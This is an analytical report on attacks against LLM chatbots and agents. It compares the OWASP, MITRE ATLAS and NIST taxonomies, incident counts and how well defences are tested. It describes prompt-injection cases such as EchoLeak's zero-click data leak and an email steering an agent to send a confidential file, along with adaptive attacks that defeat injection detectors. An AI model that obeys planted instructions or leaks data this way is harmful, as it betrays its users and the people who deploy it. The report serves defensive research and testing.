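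All three schemes describe the first step in nearly the same words. The *Indirect* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue that MITRE uses to link attacks to defences, adds that the text may be hidden from the user.

The schemes differ more in the second row. Excessive agency is a design fault that exists before anyone attacks, and a developer who finds it would remove permissions. The ATLAS technique is something the attacker does, so a security team would watch for suspicious tool calls. That could be hard, because the data may leave as part of a seemingly legitimate action (MITRE D3FEND, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*). If the employee needs an assistant that can search files and send mail, it is debatable whether the assistant's agency is excessive.

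The OWASP entries also overlap because they mix methods, design faults and results. An attack that uses one email can fall under three of the ten entries. Anyone adding up the attacks recorded under each entry would either count this one three times or have to choose one entry and hide its connection to the other two.

A similar attack, called EchoLeak, worked on a real product in 2025. The security company Aim Labs found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May, and that Aim Labs knew of no attacker who had used it. The data left when the victim's browser automatically loaded an image in the assistant's reply. No tool sent a message, so the last row of the table would need a different ATLAS technique to describe EchoLeak.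 OWASP's 2026 entry on improper output handling explicitly includes this route.

Journalists classified EchoLeak in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called it a new type of indirect prompt injection. Information Security Buzz listed it under three OWASP entries, including "LLM04 (overreliance on training data)", but no edition has an entry with that name. LLM04 was model denial of service in 2023, data and model poisoning in 2025 and supply chain in 2026. OWASP's codes are ranks, so their meanings change when the order does, and a company that keeps records by code also has to note the edition.

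Aim Labs thought the existing categories were too broad and proposed a new one, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted outside text makes a model act on privileged internal data. They compared it to "stack overflow", a kind of buffer overflow that engineers found useful to name because they could design defences against it.

The proposed category, "scope violation", is largely the confused deputy under a new name, but the narrower term might still help a developer. It draws attention to the email and the confidential file being in the same prompt, which the developer can do something about, whereas "prompt injection" draws attention to the email's wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly. EchoLeak therefore showed that the published lists lacked useful subdivisions, but it gives little reason to think they were missing whole categories.

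### What 2,200 people found in a weekend

Organisers can also invite a crowd to try attacks, rather than asking specialists to list them. In August 2023, visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked eight LLMs from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers' report, *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), records 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges, such as extracting hidden information or getting a model to produce political misinformation.

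NPR reported that a student told a chatbot that his name was the credit card number on file, then asked what his name was. The chatbot replied with the number, which it was supposed to keep secret. Few specialists would have put that sentence in a test, so a crowd can find attacks that specialists miss. All three schemes do, however, have a category for the resulting leak.

However, the exercise was seriously limited as a way of discovering new kinds of attack. A crowd is better at showing how many ways there are to carry out a known kind. The organisers had written the challenges beforehand, so participants mostly produced new examples of failures that somebody had already thought of. Participants also typed to the chatbots directly and could not plant an instruction in an email for another person's assistant to process, so even a million such conversations would have revealed nothing about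 the attack in the table above.

### Attacks as a chain

Some researchers think that any list of separate attacks is misleading. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Bruce Schneier, Ben Nassi and colleagues argue that attacks on LLM systems increasingly resemble malware campaigns, which proceed in stages. The attacker gains access through prompt injection, then uses jailbreaking to make the model do things its maker has forbidden, the equivalent of what security specialists call privilege escalation. The attacker may plant instructions in the system's memory that persist after the conversation ends, and spread the attack to other users or connected systems before doing the intended damage.

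In the kill chain, jailbreaking is a later step in an attack that starts with a prompt injection. Willison and NIST already disagree about how the two are related. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what a company does. A bank can leave jailbreaking to the model's maker if it's mainly a matter of users asking for forbidden instructions, but the bank has reason to care about it too if it's the second stage of a theft.

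MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* already describes injection as a possible foothold for the other steps of an operation, and cases in ATLAS can follow the attacker through several tactics. Schneier, Nassi and colleagues are therefore mostly proposing a new way to arrange existing elements.

Describing attacks as a chain of stages has disadvantages too. The email attack skips several stages, because an assistant that can already read the confidential file needs no jailbreak to send it, and the attacker may not care about returning. The stages help a defender who could stop an attack halfway, but they would have helped less with EchoLeak, where the assistant already had the employee's access and a single reply could send the data out.

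### How fast the catalogues grow

ATLAS has no fixed length, so its growth is more informative than OWASP's. The figures for the first release come from MITRE (2021), those for September 2025 from MITRE's update page, those for November from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the latest from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
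| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

The number of techniques has more than tripled, while the number of tactics has hardly changed. Attackers still want to get in, stay in, and find and steal something valuable, but they keep finding new ways to do so. This stability is weak evidence that MITRE has found all the tactics, because it took 14 of the original 16 from ATT&CK and the tactics are broad enough to cover almost any computer crime.

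The growth in listed techniques also overstates how quickly attackers invent them, because MITRE recruited help with the catalogue. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a project whose members included Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group. They report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and monthly updates to the catalogue. Some of the additions will be old attacks that nobody had recorded. Many of the techniques added in September 2025 concerned agents, which gave attackers new things to find out or corrupt, such as an agent's memory, settings and list of tools.

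Some changes to the lists are only in the names. MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and OWASP similarly dropped its entry on plugins, after companies had stopped using that term. Attackers could still misuse the tools it described.

A fairer test is to check how well a list covers attacks that came after it. NIST's taxonomy dates from March 2025, and EchoLeak became public that June. EchoLeak fits the taxonomy easily as an indirect prompt injection by someone who controls a resource and wants private information. Blue41's two-cent attack on a bank's assistant fits just as well, as an attempt to make the assistant perform incorrectly.

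ATLAS did less well on a test of this kind. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned reference page, reports that MITRE identified seven new techniques when it investigated attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in February 2026. The page advises readers to check its ATLAS counts independently. If the figure is right, it mainly reflects how narrow ATLAS's categories are. NIST's category "indirect prompt injection" is nearly as broad as the problem, so it can cover new attacks, whereas an ATLAS technique describes a particular method and MITRE has to add others when attackers change their methods.

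Branch steering, in which an advertisement is disguised as a cookie banner, is harder to classify under NIST's scheme. The advertisement contains no instruction, so it isn't quite a prompt injection. It is more like what NIST calls evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, as when stickers on a stop sign make a car's software mistake it for a speed limit sign. But NIST's index lists evasion only for predictive AI, which sorts and forecasts, and not for generative AI. The CV with a false line about an independent panel is hard to classify for the same reason. Both could count as integrity violations, since the system ends up serving the attacker's purpose, but that is a category based on the result, which gives little information about the method.

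A category of jailbreaks can be useful even though nobody could list every attack in it. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues group some jailbreaks under "mismatched generalization". The attacker writes a forbidden request in a form that the model learned to understand in its general training but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. The category helps testers look for attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it doesn't specify what a filter should block.

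### Do the compilers agree independently?

If separate groups arrived at the same categories, that would be some evidence against large gaps in the lists. The three organisations all include prompt injection, data poisoning and the leaking of private information. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS.

The appendix is weaker evidence than it sounds. In an article produced in partnership with OWASP, SC Media calls the nine frameworks external, but three are OWASP's own: the agentic list, a guide to data security and a scoring system for vulnerabilities. Two others are NIST documents, though neither is the taxonomy of attacks. A mapping also shows only that someone looked for a counterpart to each entry and found one.

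The groups also don't work in isolation. Zenity, which sells security for agents, helped MITRE develop its agent techniques, and Zenity's co-founder endorsed OWASP's new list in the launch announcement. Specialists read the same papers and learn of the same incidents, so their agreement doesn't rule out a threat that they have all overlooked.

For plain chatbots, the lists probably cover nearly all the broad categories of threat. The main exception is outside text that deceives a model without instructing it, which fits awkwardly into their categories. For agents, the lists of attack methods are clearly incomplete. Compilers are still adding entries quickly, and the six agencies seem right to suspect that published lists miss some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call their own taxonomy a starting point.

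Even when a list names an attack, it may give little information about it. MITRE D3FEND links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" they affect, such as files and network traffic. On its page for indirect prompt injection, the best-known attack on chatbots, the artifacts section contains only a request for contributions. A developer can read a definition of the attack there, but can't find out which defences apply.

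## What recorded incidents show about how often attacks happen

A company deciding how much to spend on defence wants to know how common an attack is, and a list of threats doesn't show that. For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP compared its practitioners' vote with records of incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as in both earlier editions, but it would have missed the top ten on incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

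RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked twelfth in the incident record, so OWASP evidently sorted the incidents into more categories than it published. RockCyber is the consultancy of Rock Lambros, who led the new edition with Steve Wilson. Lambros accepts both results and thinks the gap between them is worth studying.

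### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

OWASP gathered 7,714 records from four public sources. Three of them, CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV, list software vulnerabilities. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects cases in which AI caused harm or controversy. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. Of the records, 6,639 contained enough detail to be sorted. The other 1,075, or 14 per cent, did not affect the ranking.

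The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reported that the project's leaders argued "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgment of people who do the work. The incidents still had enough weight to move an entry up or down a tier where they differed sharply from the votes.

To see how a rarely recorded attack can stay in first place, suppose that each risk gets a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents:

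combined score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Two risks with invented scores would then compare like this:

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined, 75/25 | Combined, 50/50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| A rival | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | 72.5 |

With these weights, a lead in the vote can offset an incident deficit up to three times as large. Prompt injection leads the vote by 25 points here, so it can trail by almost 75 points on incidents and still rank higher. An attack with no recorded incidents could score 75 on votes alone. With equal weights, the other attack in the table would rank higher by a wide margin.

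OWASP probably did not just average the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the incident record, which gives a weighted average of 3.75. Invicti reports that the vote and the record fully agreed about sensitive information disclosure, which OWASP ranked second. If it was second in both, its average would be 2 and it would have taken first place. Unlike averaging ranks, a method that used scores would preserve the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

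The vote may also have been smaller than most accounts suggest. Help Net Security and Invicti both mention hundreds of practitioners, but Lambros describes the expert side as a survey of roughly 29. Perhaps hundreds of people worked on the document but only about 29 answered the survey, in which case three quarters of the ranking is based on the opinions of those 29.

Lambros measured how well the two sides agree with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

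κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the practitioners' rankings and the incident record were each divided into three equal tiers, for example, a third of the risks would fall in the same tier by chance, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean that about 47 per cent did. Lambros got 0.20, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't rule out either moderate agreement or agreement no better than chance.

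### Flaws, accidents and attacks

Three of OWASP's four sources of incident data are vulnerability databases, whose entries record flaws in products rather than harm to anyone. A flaw that criminals have exploited ten thousand times gets one entry, as does a flaw that a researcher found and nobody ever exploited. Only part of the data can therefore show what has caused real-world harm, although Advait Patel, the creator of OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows this.

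The record also includes incidents that no attacker caused. Misinformation ranked near the top of the incident count, although voters had ranked it near the bottom, and a chatbot can mislead people without an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure typically happens when users accidentally enter confidential data and the system later exposes it to others.

We also can't tell from prompt injection's twelfth-place ranking how many cases OWASP found. If each record had only one label, the category could hold at most a twelfth of the 6,639 records, or 553, but it might hold only a handful. Neither number would be a rate, because nobody knows how many chatbots were in use, how many of them processed text from strangers, or how often anyone tried to attack them.

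The well-documented cases have a similar problem because many are demonstrations. Testers or researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Blue41's two-cent transfer and the theft of MathGPT's secret key, all on live products. These cases prove that an attack could succeed. The attempts that Honeycomb reported in 2023 were real attacks, but its LLM had no access to user data, and attempts that get nothing rarely end up in a database.

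In March 2026, somebody put a backdoored version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository that had also hosted the fake PyTorch component. LiteLLM connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. The bad version was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The number of organisations affected would be smaller, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. Although the article's title refers to prompt injection, this was an attack on the software supply chain. The attacker reached victims through a routine software update and didn't need to write instructions that a chatbot would obey.

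The title refers to a different OWASP document, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. Prompt injection can cause most security failures of agents and still come twelfth in the incident record because that document is about agents, while the record covers LLM applications in general and includes harm without an attacker. An analyst who asks what set off a failure may also name prompt injection where a database lists only the faulty code that made the damage possible.

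The evidence on agents has improved. The 2025 edition of that document described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites recorded vulnerabilities, suppliers' advisories or breach reports for nearly every category. But much of the new material concerns coding agents, which write and run software for programmers and make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. Programmers are used to reporting flaws in public, whereas a bank has good reasons to fix its assistant quietly when something goes wrong. Coding agents may therefore appear more dangerous than other agents partly because their users publish more.

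### Why prompt injection is rarely recorded

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database and the danger looks smaller than it is. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

This explanation is weak because it would fit almost any number of incidents. If OWASP had found thousands of prompt injections, people would have called that proof of the danger too. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. If defences are falling behind, they are unlikely to be the reason there are so few successful attacks.

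Restricted permissions could explain the shortage of reported attacks better than filters do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record and not the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." If this explanation is right, prompt injections succeed all the time but achieve so little that nobody reports them, and filters might be doing very little to stop them.

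Defence can explain a low count of recorded attacks mainly at organisations with competent security teams. If it does, organisations with weak defences should be suffering many more attacks than those with strong ones. Comparing the two groups would test this, but the comparison would have to include failed attempts, which companies mostly keep to themselves. It would also have to exclude jailbreaks from the companies' totals of blocked attacks.

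Another explanation, from Lambros, is that victims don't notice the attacks. Security software checks for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output. A model acting on a planted instruction produces none of these. He writes that it "acts certain", which monitoring systems treat as a sign that it is working properly. In the AgentDojo run described earlier, for example, the agent sent the attacker money and then answered the user's question correctly.

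The number of recorded attacks may be nearly useless as a guide to the real number, because an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it, reports it and labels it correctly. Suppose 10,000 prompt injections succeed in a year. If victims notice 5 per cent of them and report a tenth of those, and 40 per cent of the reports are labelled correctly, the record will contain 20. It would also contain 20 if only 50 attacks had succeeded and 40 per cent of them had been noticed, reported and labelled correctly. A reader therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the problem is serious or very small.

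Companies could measure the first of those percentages themselves. A bank could plant harmless instructions in its own test accounts, without telling the staff who monitor the assistant, and count how many the staff catch. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that companies should put more effort into detecting failures quickly and finding their exact cause, and less into adding approval steps. He was talking about how to secure agents, but better detection would also produce a better record of incidents.

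The third percentage depends on what the databases include. As Lambros explains, a CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no version number or patch, and there may be no supplier who agrees that anything is broken. EchoLeak was unusual because Microsoft accepted that it had something to fix.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* collected 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned LLM components, from January 2025 to January 2026, and classified 100 of them by hand under OWASP's 2025 categories. Most of the vulnerabilities fitted existing labels for faults in code, while prompt injection and supply chain risks were underrepresented. One vulnerability was officially labelled "improper control of code generation". That label correctly describes the programming fault, but the attack worked through prompts and text written by the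 model, so a count of labels would not show that an LLM was involved.

OWASP's classifiers read whole records, so they could catch some cases that a label misses, but only if the person who wrote the record mentioned the prompt. OWASP's categories also overlap, and if the classifiers gave each record a single label, some prompt injections may be counted as sensitive information disclosure. OWASP could check this by having people read a random sample of records and note the cause and the result of each incident separately. Recounting the same incidents this way might move prompt injection a long way up the ranking.

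Practitioners may also overstate the danger, because many of those involved have a commercial interest in security. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Lambros works for Zenity, also a security company, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. OWASP lists F5 and WitnessAI among the project's new sponsors. This doesn't mean that the voters were insincere, but people who work on a problem every day tend to think it is important.

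Laboratory evidence strongly suggests that prompt injection is a real threat, but criminals plausibly seldom use it. A thief who can get a malicious package downloaded 47,000 times in three hours, or buy a stolen password, has little reason to experiment with the wording of emails meant to trick an assistant. Researchers could test this by putting decoy assistants online, with fake customer records and payment tools, then counting the attacks and recording who makes them and how. Insurance claims would also help, because companies have to explain how they lost money when they file them.

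Practitioners could be right to put prompt injection first even if attacks are rare. Help Net Security describes the vote as being about which risks matter most, and people can reasonably worry more about a rare attack that empties an account than about a common one that wastes ten minutes. The vote could therefore differ from the incident record, which measures how often attacks happen.

Of these explanations, misfiling has the most direct evidence, because researchers have examined the advisories and found the gap. That evidence can't establish how large the real number is, though. OWASP's explanation is the defence effect, which so far is mainly an interpretation of the same low count it is supposed to explain. A company could sensibly follow Lambros's advice to spend first where the vote and the record agree. By Invicti's account, that means protecting sensitive information and limiting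 what agents can do, both of which would also reduce the damage from a prompt injection.

### The wave that the NCSC expects

David C warned in December 2025 that prompt injection could bring a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection. Nothing in OWASP's count looks like such a wave. But prompt injection was named only four years ago, and the worst period for SQL injection came well after its first four years.

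The comparison may make the forecast look more plausible than it is, because companies have adopted chatbots much faster than they built websites in the 1990s. If the danger grew with the number of systems, some sign of it might have appeared by now. But many early chatbots had no tools and little worth stealing. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. If London is right, systems in which an injection could do serious harm have been common for only a year or two.

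One year of data can't show whether attacks are becoming more or less common. Wilson said that 2026 was the first time in three years of making the list that the project had enough incidents to use. If OWASP repeats the exercise with the same sources and classifiers, the counts can be compared, although a higher count could still mean that more people were looking for incidents.

A wave of prompt injection attacks could also be recorded under another category, such as excessive agency. Both the voters and the incident record supported that category's rise, which OWASP's leaders take as a sign that agents are where the damage is happening. Some of those cases will involve agents that caused damage on their own, but others could involve agents that somebody manipulated, classified by the permissions that made the damage possible. A forecaster who watched only the prompt injection category would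 miss these attacks.

### What companies have to report

Voluntary databases depend on someone choosing to publish, so a legal duty to report might give a better count. The European Union has introduced such a duty for part of the problem. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Manufacturers must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a platform run by the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. Constantin reports that penalties can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that the rest of the law applies from December 2027.

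These reports should be better evidence of attacks than a vulnerability database, because the duty to report a flaw starts only when somebody is using it. EchoLeak's discoverers had seen no attacker exploit it, so Microsoft would not have had to report it on that evidence. It would have had to if it had learned that an attacker had used the flaw to steal files.

The law is less likely to cover attacks that depend on how a company has set up its chatbot. Constantin notes that the law governs products, not how organisations deploy agents. In David C's bank example, no single component is faulty, and the harm arises because the bank gave the assistant a payment tool and let it process strangers' messages. It isn't obvious which manufacturer would have to report a vulnerability, or in which product.

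Other laws may require a report because of what an attack does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, an organisation in the EU generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach of personal data. If a hidden instruction made a chatbot reveal customers' addresses, the company might have to report the leak. But the rule would apply because personal data leaked, so the regulator could receive the report, and even fine the company, without anyone counting the case as a prompt injection. If the chatbot had sent money to a thief and revealed no personal data, the bank might record it only as payment fraud.

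## Whether defences can be tested reliably

Companies test their chatbots to find weaknesses before a thief or a regulator does. The testers attack the chatbot and report the percentage of attacks that succeed. Six national agencies gave no figures when they called reliable validation of agents nearly impossible, but developers, governments and academics have published many.

### Detecting, marking and training

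Most defences tested this way work on the model or its input text. A detector is a separate, usually much smaller model trained on ordinary text and known attacks to classify text as safe or suspicious. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector all work like this, and Google offers a detector called Model Armor. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the LLM. But a detector may classify a piece of text in isolation, a weakness shown by Blue41's test on a bank.

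Marking separates outside content from the rest of the prompt, as the tags around the CV do in David C's example. Microsoft researchers proposed a version called spotlighting in 2024, and the company still uses it alongside a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A simpler method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is less likely to stray from it.

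Developers can also train the LLM to rank instructions by source. They give it examples in which instructions conflict and reward it for following the one with more authority, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything on a web page. Meta SecAlign and the earlier StruQ were trained on examples that contain injected instructions. However, training only makes the model tend to follow the ranking. The model still has to recognise which source a sentence came from, and it seems to do this largely by style.

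MELON, one of the more inventive defences, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the material the agent fetched. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection.

Researchers often test defences with AgentDojo, which pairs an ordinary task for the agent with a goal for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Careful testers also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

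### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the original tests had been too easy. Many developers had used a fixed set of attacks, often ones that had worked on older models, and others had used general-purpose attack software without adapting it to the defence.

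The new tests were adaptive. In the automated ones, a program tried text on the defended system, scored the results and used the best attempts to write better ones. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part.

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that 2 per cent of attacks on the model succeeded on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search raised this to 96 per cent. The same model offered the best balance of safety and usefulness in AgentDyn, which used fixed attacks. StruQ failed in every case tested. Of two defences against jailbreaking, RPO failed in 98 per cent of cases and Circuit Breakers in all of them.

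Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed and the adaptive attack on the same models when they tested defences that protect an agent from outside text. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for one column, which is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
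| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new detector on that model with that attack would have got a perfect score even if the detector did nothing.

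Nasr and colleagues write that marking and sandwiching offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is true of Gemini, but it seems inconsistent with their figures for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. They expect a more persistent search for attacks to eliminate this difference. PIGuard was the strongest defence for Gemini, but it almost halved the share of ordinary tasks completed.

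The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and after each attempt against a detector they received its confidence score. A stranger who emails an office worker gets no such feedback, but somebody who wants to rob a bank's customers can open an account there and practise on his own assistant. Successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence, so practising wouldn't take long.

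The choice of tests also limits how widely the findings apply. Nasr and colleagues left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered relatively unrealistic for agents at the time, although the bank Starling launched its payment assistant five months later. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their findings therefore apply to defences that depend on a model's judgment, which include nearly everything a company can buy and install quickly.

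People did better than the search software. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75 per cent.

In the contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8 per cent) than without it (9.3 per cent). A filter that blocks some attacks can hardly make the rest more effective. More likely, the people who attacked the defended version were more skilled, or had already practised on the undefended one. An attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the defence, and in a contest nobody controls who the attackers are.

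### The US agent-hijacking evaluation

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found much the same gap between old and new attacks in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting injections in AgentDojo.

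The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The staff then worked with testers from Britain's AISI to develop new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks that they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and messaging service, although nobody had designed them for those settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the target company.

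CAISI also measured success rates separately for five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but stealing the files succeeded much less often, and getting the agent to download and run a malicious program succeeded more often. A single average gives a harmless email and a malicious program equal weight, so a company could lower its rate by blocking only the emails and be hardly any safer.

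The staff then tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, because an LLM's responses to the same attack vary.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent and n is 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is therefore more likely than not to fail against someone who can try 100 times.

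Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. By the formula, CAISI's 57 per cent should have risen to practically 100 per cent after 25 attempts, but it reached only 80 per cent. This is probably because the average combined goals that the model was easily tricked into serving with others for which attacks nearly always failed. Suppose an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43 per cent of situations.

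Repeated attempts also make attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent and 99 per cent.

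Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 0 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts that repeating it would also fail. But the search broke the same undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios, because each attempt built on the ones before. Defenders can learn too. A bank that notices the first 50 unusual payment references may block the sender before the next one arrives. Laboratory tests seldom give the defence this advantage.

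### The public competitions

Gray Swan has run the largest tests with human attackers. In its first big contest for agents, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, people could attack an assistant directly by talking to it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of a user who gets a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

Later that year Gray Swan, AISI and several developers held a contest limited to indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

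In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply showed no sign of it. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts, but in more than half of those cases the reply showed some sign of it. If the action was a payment, the money would still have been sent. The published rates therefore understate how often the agents did harm, although they are a better guide to how often a user would have failed to notice.

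Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single exchange, because contestants knew things a real attacker would have to find out, such as the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. But the rates include everyone's failed attempts, even beginners', and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information would presumably succeed more often than the average contestant, so "upper bound" is too strong.

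Together with The Decoder's figures, the contest shows how many attack success rates a single model can have:

| What the testers counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Successful attempts in the public contest | 0.5% |
| Successes when testers replayed attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Success of a single strong attack in Gray Swan's separate test | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts in that test | 33.6% |
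| Contest scenarios in which anybody succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts in the separate test | 63% |

None of these figures is wrong, but a company will quote the top row if it wants to look good and the bottom row if it is selling extra protection.

Some findings hold whichever figure is used. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that models from different companies share a weakness. Successes also kept rising roughly in step with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

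CAISI helped to analyse the data, and its staff argue in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that tests have to keep changing because real attackers change their methods. The organisers have acted on this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest on the software that companies run their agents in.

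The prizes have grown as well. The 2025 contest on indirect injection offered 40,000 dollars. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* a new programme in October with 300,000 dollars in prizes. More money should attract better attackers, which would make the tests more realistic but harder to compare with earlier ones. For example, if attacks on a model succeed at the same rate while the contestants improve, the model has become more secure.

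According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break of the 24 models in the latest general round (16 to 27 November 2026), with 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 per cent. These rates cover jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, because Gray Swan's contests collect both.

### The case that models have improved

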